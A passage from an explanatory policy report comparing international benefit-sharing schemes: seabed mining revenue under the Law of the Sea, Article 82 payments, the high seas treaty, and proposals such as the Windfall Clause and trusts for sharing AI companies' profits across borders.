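| Brazil | $2.3 million | $12.2 million | $23.6 million | 11 cents |
| Nigeria | $1.9 million | $9.9 million | $19.2 million | 8 cents |
| Kenya | $656,000 | $3.4 million | $6.6 million | 12 cents |
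| Malawi | $240,000 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million | 11 cents |
| Marshall Islands | $11,000 | $57,000 | $111,000 | $3 |

Even the largest of these payments would be trivial compared with the roughly $31 million a year that the Marshall Islands earned from selling access to its tuna, and seabed mining might harm that industry.

Greenpeace, which opposes seabed mining, commissioned the study, and Bombaka and Tippet support a moratorium. But their scenario is fairly generous to the industry, because it assumes that six mines will open, with the first three starting in 2028. The mining companies' share, about $15 billion a year, is revenue, and nobody knows how much of it would be profit. The Authority's income could also be higher than they estimate. Its Council has discussed an extra charge that would make the total tax on seabed mining similar to that on land, even if the sponsoring state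 offers a tax exemption, according to IISD's *ISA Council to Engage in Intersessional Work on Deep Sea Mining Code*.

### Dividing the money between countries

The Finance Committee has studied three formulas that start with a country's population and then adjust for its average income. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) reports that one of them produced the least inequality:

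*Country's weight* = √(*share of population* × *average income of all members* ÷ *country's income per person*)

A country's share of the money is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Because of the square root, a country with four times another's population gets only twice as much if their incomes are equal. A country with a quarter of another's income gets twice as much if their populations are equal.

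| Country | Share of members' population | Income per person | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 20.51% | $1,916 | 7.23% |
| China | 21.23% | $9,320 | 3.34% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1.25% | $500 | 3.50% |
| Somalia | 0.22% | $107 | 3.19% |

Somalia would get about 41 times as much per person as India. Its lower income explains a factor of about four, and its smaller population explains a factor of nearly ten. The formula therefore helps small countries even more than poor ones. This makes some sense if states are the beneficiaries, but it is harder to defend if the seabed belongs equally to all people.

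Bombaka and Tippet used a newer version of the formula, which also takes into account how vulnerable a country is. In their results, Brazil gets more than Nigeria, although Nigeria has more people and a much lower average income. That suggests the choice of formula could matter a great deal to individual countries, even with so little money to divide.

Under all of these formulas the money would go to governments rather than directly to people. The United States would get nothing, because it is not a member.

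### The alternative of one common fund

Because each country would receive so little money, the Authority could instead pool the proceeds and pay for things that many countries can use. In July 2025 its members asked for a detailed plan for a Common Heritage Fund, and Cooper wrote the plan as an independent consultant.

In Cooper's plan, a formula would set the most that each country could receive, but a country would have to propose a suitable project to get any money. It could apply for up to $15,000 to help prepare its proposal. A separate part of the fund would support regional centers for training and research.

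The Finance Committee has leaned toward projects related to the ocean, a restriction that would suit landlocked countries such as Malawi poorly. Some governments have suggested using the money to fight climate change and infectious diseases instead. Either approach could do more good than sending each Kenyan 12 cents. But Bombaka and Tippet object that the current proposals guarantee no minimum payment to developing countries, and that research and training may become the main benefit only because there is too little cash to share.

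In July 2026 the Committee was still discussing whether to share the money directly or indirectly. Jamaica, Costa Rica, Brazil and Argentina wanted to keep other methods open, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026).

### Article 82 and the outer continental shelf

The Convention contains a separate sharing rule for oil, gas and minerals that a country extracts from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Many governments had wanted this outer shelf to be part of the common heritage, but they let coastal states have it in return for payments under Article 82.

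The coastal state owes nothing for the first five years of production at a site. It owes 1% of the value in the sixth year, 2% in the seventh, and so on up to 7% in the twelfth year and every year after that. Suppose a site produces $1 billion of oil a year:

| Year of production | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0% | $0 |
| 6 | 1% | $10 million |
| 7 | 2% | $20 million |
| 8 | 3% | $30 million |
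| 9 | 4% | $40 million |
| 10 | 5% | $50 million |
| 11 | 6% | $60 million |
| 12 | 7% | $70 million |
| Total, years 1–12 | | $280 million |

The payments total 2.3% of the $12 billion produced in those years. The real percentage could be lower, because many oil fields produce most in their early years, when no payment is due. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral does not have to pay at all.

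The state makes these payments through the Authority, which must distribute them with particular regard to the least developed and landlocked countries, and Malawi is both. The payments depend on the value of production, so a loss by the oil company doesn't exempt the coastal state from paying.

No state appears to have paid under Article 82 yet. Canada may be the first, if Equinor goes ahead with its planned Bay du Nord oil project about 500 kilometers off Newfoundland. The United States owes nothing because it never joined the Convention, but in 2023 it announced the limits of its outer shelf, an area of about one million square kilometers.

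### American licenses and an unfinished mining code

In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, announced that its American subsidiary would seek permission to mine the international seabed under the 1980 law. On April 24 President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits. He also asked them to study whether an international benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible. The company applied five days later.

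Until then, The Metals Company had worked through the Authority. Its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts for sites that the Authority had reserved for developing countries. Nauru and Tonga can gain as sponsors, but the arrangement also gave the Canadian company access to sites that other miners had already surveyed.

Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, warned that mining outside the system would be "a violation of international law". China made a similar objection. The American government says that it is not bound by a convention it never joined, and that mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas, like fishing. Its critics answer that the common heritage principle now binds every country. The United States voted for the principle in 1970, which helps the critics' case, but it has long maintained that companies may mine without a treaty.

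The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the US agency in charge of these licenses, has since certified The Metals Company's application to explore. Conservation groups sued over the certification on September 30, 2026, arguing that the agency had kept relevant documents from the public, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects a decision on its exploration license and mining permit by mid-December. Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports that a second company, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early stage of the same process in June.

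The Trump administration has also begun to lease the seabed in American waters, where Part XI does not apply. Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, about 19 cents an acre.

The Authority opened an inquiry into contractors that try to mine outside its rules, largely because of two subsidiaries of The Metals Company, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026*. The subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court, in what EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes as the Chamber's first contentious case. Some cooperation has continued despite the dispute. In July the Authority extended a disputed exploration contract, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator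 delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts but still has no rules for commercial mining. Its July 2026 meeting ended without a finished mining code. Members disagree about whether mining should start yet, and 46 countries now want a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the environmental risks. Other members and the contractors are impatient. Many contractors have spent less on exploration than they planned and blame the missing rules.

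A moratorium would also postpone any payments to poor countries. Its supporters can reply that a payment of 12 cents per Kenyan is too small to justify the risk of damaging an ecosystem that may take centuries or longer to recover.

### The high seas treaty

The 2023 high seas treaty, which took effect on January 17, 2026, has a different sharing rule for the genetic material of plants, animals and microbes from waters and seabed beyond national jurisdiction. A company might use an enzyme from a deep-sea microbe in a medicine. The treaty does not cover minerals, but it lists the common heritage of humankind among its principles.

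Researchers must share access to their samples and data. From the start, rich member countries must also pay into a fund, adding half as much again to their contributions to the treaty's ordinary budget. The fund therefore has some income before any medicine reaches the market and, unlike the Cali Fund, doesn't depend on voluntary payments from companies.

The members can later add payments linked to commercial use, such as a percentage of sales. If they cannot reach consensus, three-quarters of them can decide, although a country that needs time may delay applying the decision for up to four years. Unlike in the Authority's Council, no single country can veto the decision. But the members have not yet held their first conference, which is due by January 2027, and the United States has signed but not ratified the treaty.

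### How far the comparison with AI goes

Governments agreed to share the seabed's wealth before anyone had earned it. That should be the easiest time to agree, which is partly why O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies sign their windfall clause early. But in 1970, countries agreed only on a principle. By the time they settled the terms in 1982, the United States knew that its companies were among the few that could mine the seabed, so it knew what it would be giving up. Everyone already knows which countries have the leading AI companies, so negotiators today would start from a harder position than Pardo did.

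Reagan's objections also suggest that an AI treaty would probably meet more resistance if it required companies to hand over their models, or the United States to export advanced chips, than if it required a share of revenue. The 1994 agreement dropped the forced sale of technology and kept the sharing of money. Even this milder version of Part XI did not win over the Senate.

An international body cannot easily stop a powerful country from acting outside its rules, but doing so has drawbacks. The Convention forbids its members to recognize mining rights that a company acquires outside the system, so a company with only an American permit might have trouble selling its metals or hiring ships in member countries. The Metals Company's subsidiaries are still fighting over their contracts with the Authority, which suggests that they value those contracts. AI companies also depend on foreign customers,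 but no treaty yet requires governments to turn away a company that refuses to share.

The comparison with AI is weakest on ownership. Nobody owned the nodules, so Pardo was asking states to give up claims that most had not yet made. A government that took shares in OpenAI or Anthropic on the world's behalf could face demands for compensation from their current owners. The Authority can also make sharing a condition of permission to mine, but nobody needs an international body's permission to train an AI model.

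One practical advantage of AI is that its companies already have large revenues. A charge of 1% on a company with $100 billion in annual revenue would raise $1 billion, slightly more than the Authority would collect from all six imaginary mines.

Article 82 may be a better model for AI than the common heritage principle, because it applies to resources that a state already controls. Its final rate of 7% would raise $7 billion a year from the same company. Coastal states accepted the charge because they wanted other countries to recognize their rights to the outer shelf. OpenAI's owners lack that incentive, because they don't need countries such as Malawi to recognize their shares.

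## What would make a promise to share across borders credible?

A company that is still losing money can pledge 1% of a trillion-dollar profit at almost no cost. If it ever earns that profit, the pledge will cost $10 billion a year, and shareholders, employees and the home state will all want the money for other purposes. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that someone has good reason to make a promise now but to break it later. A commitment is credible if the promiser will still have reason to keep it when it falls due, or will be unable to break it.

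### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose the United States agrees to give other countries a share *s* of *W*, its yearly gains from AI. In return they cooperate, for instance by enforcing American export controls, which is worth *V* a year to the United States. If the United States stops paying, it gets one more year of cooperation for free and then none. The discount factor *d* measures its patience. If *d* is 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

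*Value of paying every year*: (*V* − *sW*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

*Value of stopping now*: *V*

Paying is at least as good as stopping as long as:

*sW* ≤ *dV*

In other words, this year's payment must be no larger than the present value of next year's cooperation. If *s* is 1%, *V* is $20 billion and *d* is 0.9, the United States would pay at most $18 billion, so the promise fails once *W* passes $1.8 trillion. If the government were less patient, perhaps because an election was near, and *d* were 0.5, the promise would fail once *W* passed $1 trillion.

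The result changes if cooperation becomes more valuable as the gains grow. In the last column of the table, *V* is always set to 2% of *W*.

| Yearly gains | Payment owed (1%) | Most it would pay if *V* stays at $20 billion | Most it would pay if *V* is 2% of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $18 billion | $9 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $18 billion | $18 billion |
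| $1.8 trillion | $18 billion | $18 billion | $32.4 billion |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $18 billion | $90 billion |

If *V* grows in proportion to *W*, the size of the gains no longer affects whether the United States keeps paying. With these numbers, it keeps paying if cooperation is worth at least 1.11% of the gains.

*V* could grow as a country's companies earn more from foreign customers, because the country would have more to lose from foreign restrictions. But *V* could also shrink, as it did when Chad became rich enough to do without the World Bank. Advanced AI might reduce *V* in the same way by making its home state less dependent on foreign workers, suppliers and allies.

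The formula leaves out conscience and reputation. It also assumes that the other countries would stop cooperating, even if stopping hurt them too. Those countries can make the same calculation, and if they expect the payments to end next year, they may cooperate less this year, which could end the deal early.

### How the Windfall Clause works

The Windfall Clause is meant to get companies to sign a promise to share while it still costs them little. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe and colleagues worked it out in detail, with OpenAI among their funders. They measure a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output and apply rates that rise with that share, like income tax brackets. The dollar amounts below assume world output of $120 trillion.

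| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on profit in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $240 billion on the rest. The total, $250.8 billion, is about 10% of its profit and would provide $30 for everyone on Earth. Payments would begin at about the level of Alphabet's 2024 profit, which was about $120 billion, and Anthropic is far below that level.

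O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration, but they give reasons for the design. The 1% rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity. Small early payments would get a company used to paying and help prove in court that it meant to be bound. They would also give the distributor practice at passing on money before the sums became enormous. Because the total rises smoothly, a company never gains by hiding a little profit to stay below a threshold.

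Signing early is cheap because a windfall is unlikely and far away. In one example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. With future costs discounted by 10% a year, the expected cost of signing is $649 million in today's terms. That is about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away in cash that year.

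Under the same method, the expected cost would be about $170 billion, more than 260 times as much, if the windfall were ten years away and the chance were 10%. A company that waits until it can foresee the windfall will probably not sign, because the promise will have become too expensive.

### Is the clause legal, and has anyone signed?

Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business judgment, but they expect a company's donations to be reasonable. As a guide, they have looked to the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, which was 10% of taxable income when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. A windfall payment could exceed that limit.

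O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when it was signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, shortly after investors valued the company at about $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. The options look extremely generous in hindsight, but nobody knew in 2005 what they would be worth.

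They also think the contract would be hard to undo. The contract would be safest if the distributor took on duties of its own, such as publicizing the company's gifts, because courts enforce exchanges more readily than one-sided promises. Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to challenge the contract. After that, a Delaware court would be reluctant to take away the rights of a distributor that had done nothing wrong.

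This defense of the directors weakens as the expected cost rises, so it was easier to make in 2020 than it is now. It matters more for Alphabet than for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are public benefit corporations and whose directors therefore have more freedom to be generous.

No frontier AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues found that OpenAI was the only company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a threshold, and OpenAI has since removed its profit cap. Anthropic's public benefit fund is similar in that its stake can rise with the company's value, but the board may choose not to add the extra shares. Before Google went public in 2004, it said it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to charity, and it followed through the next year. This is only a modest precedent, since a 20% pledge would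 be much harder to keep.

### Objections to the clause

A company might try to avoid paying by moving profits to a subsidiary, paying dividends first, or selling its best AI system to a company that has not signed. To address the first, the contract could count the profits of the whole corporate group. The law already forbids a company from paying dividends out of money it needs for its debts. If the company sold the system for a fair price, that price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues expect other loopholes would remain.

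The company could also refuse to pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's essay on English contract law, argues that this will often be cheaper. Suppose a company owes $100 billion and the distributor has a 60% chance of winning the full amount in court. Refusing would cost the company $60 billion on average, plus legal fees. The distributor's position is even worse if the company sells a promising system before any windfall arrives, because a judge might dismiss the lost profits as "remote speculation".

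The essay recommends that companies consider promising shares instead of cash. English courts usually award money for a broken contract, but they are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique, such as a special class of shares. A companion piece, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, warns that differences between English and Delaware law could make a clause harder to enforce in the United Kingdom.

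Investors might also prefer a rival that has not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and letting new investors buy shares with a prior claim on the profits. Another solution is a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) study such a clause in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, using a mathematical model of an AI race.

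In their model, safety work slows a company down, so companies that badly want to win neglect it. The winner's chance of avoiding a disaster is:

*Safety* = *lead* ÷ (*k* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

The lead is how far the winner's capability exceeds that of the runner-up. The number *e* measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, from 0 (no loss at all) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause reduces *k* from 1 to:

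*k* = (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *g*)

Here *p* is the share of the prize that companies pledge, and *g* measures how much they dislike giving the money to the chosen causes, on the same scale as *e*. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and *e* is 0.8. Without a clause, the chance of avoiding disaster is 37.5%. If companies pledge half of the prize and *g* is 0.2, losing matters less because the winner has to give half away, so *k* falls to about 0.56 and the chance rises to 67.5%.

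Bova and colleagues find that companies in their model rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. This is encouraging, but it applies only to companies that are still racing. A company that has already won no longer needs its rivals to be careful, so it would need some other reason to pay. Bova and colleagues call this the largest concern about credibility, and their model does not remove it.

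*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* predicts the opposite about racing. It argues that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers, who would gain power if they had a say in where the money went and might then race harder. This objection is much weaker if an independent distributor makes those decisions.

The home state is a harder problem because it could nationalize the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a government would hesitate to do this if the company had promised money to the rest of the world, because other countries would object. But they acknowledge that signing such a promise could also draw the government's attention to how much it could take.

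A private contract can't prevent a tax, either. If a government took 60% of a company's additional profit and the clause required the company to pay out 50%, with neither payment reducing the other, the company would owe 110% of that profit. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore let a fair global tax replace the clause, and an independent body would judge which taxes qualified. They would not want a poorly designed national tax to replace it, but the government could collect that tax anyway.

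Governments can block a gift even when the donor is willing. A Belgian company, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, made huge profits from Congolese uranium while the atomic bomb was being developed. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor turned it down because he didn't want people to notice how large the profits were.

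O'Keefe and colleagues give detailed answers, but they do not present the clause as a flawless solution. They hoped it would start a debate about better ones.

### What became of the Windfall Trust

The 2020 report sketched three possible distributors. The first was a fund run by experts, who would pay for whatever improved people's lives most per dollar. The second would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. The third, called the Windfall Trust, would make every living person an equal beneficiary.

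A trust like this could give the farmer in Malawi the standing he lacks under OpenAI's mission, because he would be one of the trust's beneficiaries. For the expert fund, O'Keefe and colleagues borrowed a different solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. The fund's charter would give an outside party the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they misused the money.

A nonprofit later took the Windfall Trust's name. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes an early plan in which the trust's assets would belong to all of humanity. The trust would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the minimum everyone received. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes its aim as a social safety net that anyone in the world could use.

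More recently the nonprofit has worked on policy for governments. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* warns that governments have no clear plan for a large economic disruption and presents a guide to possible responses. The nonprofit's working groups, which OpenAI helps to fund, should report in 2027. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* points out that the Sanders and Trump plans raise questions about international inequality. But no AI company appears to have agreed to give the nonprofit a share of any windfall, so for now it has little to distribute.

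### Deals between governments

Governments could share AI's gains in exchange for something they want. Dennis and colleagues discuss a "grand bargain" in which countries get AI's benefits if they join an agreement on safety. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American program that shared peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an AI project led by the United States and its allies. Users in member countries could access its model over the internet, or a licensed local company could run and adapt it. The paper also argues for sharing with countries outside the project, on moral and practical grounds. The practical argument is that misuse of AI in a poor country could harm people in rich ones, just as an accident in a badly run laboratory could start a pandemic.

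That gives a country like Malawi something to bargain with, even if it has no chips or AI companies. If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more profitable, Malawi's cooperation on safety would become more valuable too, as the formula requires. But if rich countries paid others not to build dangerous AI, a government might start building it just to have something to give up.

Sharing could also discourage countries from racing. A government that trusted a rival to share the proceeds might choose the steady income over an expensive race it would probably lose. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing the technology itself could instead encourage racing, because a country that was far behind might get close enough to try to win.

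Another of their options avoids that risk. An international body could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends across borders. Its income would tend to rise as AI companies prospered, which is also when workers might lose the most.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) combines economic redistribution, the transfer of technology and skills, and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. The last two are hard to reconcile, because a model that helps a Kenyan laboratory design vaccines may also help someone else design a weapon.

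Conditional sharing can also leave a country more dependent. If Kenya built its clinics around an American AI system and the United States later withdrew it, the clinics might be worse off than if they had never adopted it. Dennis and colleagues also worry about conditions that would require a country to use one company's cloud services or forbid it to develop competing models.

Wiaterek and Snoeij think benefit sharing is likely to strengthen the United States and China, because other countries must choose between them as suppliers. They point to earlier disappointments, including agreements on genetic resources and the promise that space exploration would benefit all humankind. They suggest that countries with some leverage could demand better terms, mainly citing India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote.

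### Who could undo each arrangement, and at what price?

| Device | Who could undo it | Price of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a trust abroad | The company's home state or the trust's host country | Lawsuits and nervous foreign investors |
| Automatic payments | The legislature or company that set them up | A visible decision and lost cooperation |
| Treaty | Any member that leaves | The treaty's other benefits |
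| Dependence on foreign chip suppliers | The home state, by building its own supply | Many years and very large investments |
| Access through a company's servers | The company or its home state | Lost customers and goodwill |
| A model people have already downloaded | Practically nobody | Does not apply |

Suppose Anthropic gave 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at its stock market debut, to independent trustees in Switzerland. Anthropic could not later take the shares back. They would also rise in value if the company grew, so the trust would not need a new promise about future profits.

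The United States would still have considerable power over those shares. It normally withholds 30% of dividends paid to foreigners unless a treaty or exemption applies, so a $1 billion dividend might reach the trust as $700 million. Sanders's bill would reduce the trust's 5% stake to 2.5%. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that a tax paid in shares is constitutional, citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

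The government can also block transfers for foreign policy reasons. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York. Moving the trustees to Switzerland would offer limited protection, because Delaware law treats shares in a Delaware company as located in Delaware, wherever the owner lives. The trust could sell some shares and invest elsewhere, but it would then gain less if their price later rose.

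Outright seizure would be expensive for the United States because the Constitution requires compensation, and foreigners with trillions of dollars in American shares might start to sell. The country hosting the trust could also seize the trust's assets, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up trusts in several countries and cutting off any that a government captures.

Automatic payments are easier to cancel, but somebody has to propose canceling them and defend the decision. If lawmakers must approve each payment, as Alaska's do, they can end the program by doing nothing.

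A treaty would bind the United States under international law, but presidents have left treaties without asking Congress. Joining one is harder, and the Senate never approved even the softened 1994 seabed agreement. A treaty would be more likely to last if leaving it meant losing something Americans valued, such as access to foreign markets or inspections of Chinese AI laboratories.

Chip suppliers have the strongest bargaining position today. They include TSMC in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States needed help from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to control the supply of chips to China. These governments could demand a share of AI's gains in return, but probably for their own citizens. They would also lose important customers if they carried out a threat to stop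 supplying the United States, which is trying to make more chips at home.

People who receive access to AI now don't have to trust anyone to pay them later. If access is worth $10 to someone today, it is better than a 20% chance of $40 later, which is worth $8 on average even before discounting. Companies could make access more valuable by charging less in poor countries. Dennis and colleagues calculate that a $20 monthly subscription costs at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. However, customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price.

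A company can cut off access through its servers overnight, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says open release lets communities in developing regions study and adapt advanced AI, but that this benefit doesn't settle whether a company should release a particular model. Nobody can withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, and it will become outdated.

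Placing shares in a trust early seems the best protection against a company that changes its mind. It protects much less against the company's home government, which will respect the arrangement only if it would lose more than it would gain by interfering.

### Six questions for any new promise

- **Recipients:** Who exactly will benefit, and where do they live?
- **Amount:** How much will they get, or what formula determines it?
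- **Trigger:** What event starts the payments, and can the payer avoid it?
- **Payer:** Which company, government or fund owes the money?
- **Enforcer:** Who can go to court or impose a penalty if the payer doesn't pay?
- **Cost of breaking it:** What would the payer lose, and will that loss grow along with the payments?

Suppose an imaginary American company, Larkspur AI, promises to give 2% of its pre-tax profit to "the world's poorest people" through its own foundation in any year when that profit reaches $50 billion.

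| Question | Larkspur's pledge |
|---|---|
| Recipients | The poorest people in the world, with no income limit or method for finding them |
| Amount | 2% of profit, or $1.2 billion on a profit of $60 billion |
| Trigger | A profit of $50 billion |
| Payer | Larkspur, but perhaps not its subsidiaries |
| Enforcer | Nobody independent of the company |
| Cost of breaking it | Bad publicity |

The pledge has a clear formula, but $1.2 billion is only $1.46 for each of the 820 million people who live on less than $3 a day. The trigger also gives Larkspur a reason to hold down its reported profit. On a profit of $50.5 billion it would owe $1.01 billion and keep $49.49 billion, while on $49.9 billion it would owe nothing and keep all $49.9 billion.

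Larkspur could fix the trigger by paying only on profit above $50 billion, at a higher rate to make up for the smaller base. It could include its subsidiaries and sign a contract with an independent distributor that had the right to sue. It could also deposit some of its shares with the distributor, which would keep them if Larkspur stopped paying. The shares would probably rise in value as profits grew, so the penalty for breaking the promise would grow along with the payments. A court might refuse to enforce the forfeit if it was far out of proportion to the missed payment, and the United States could still tax or block payments sent abroad.
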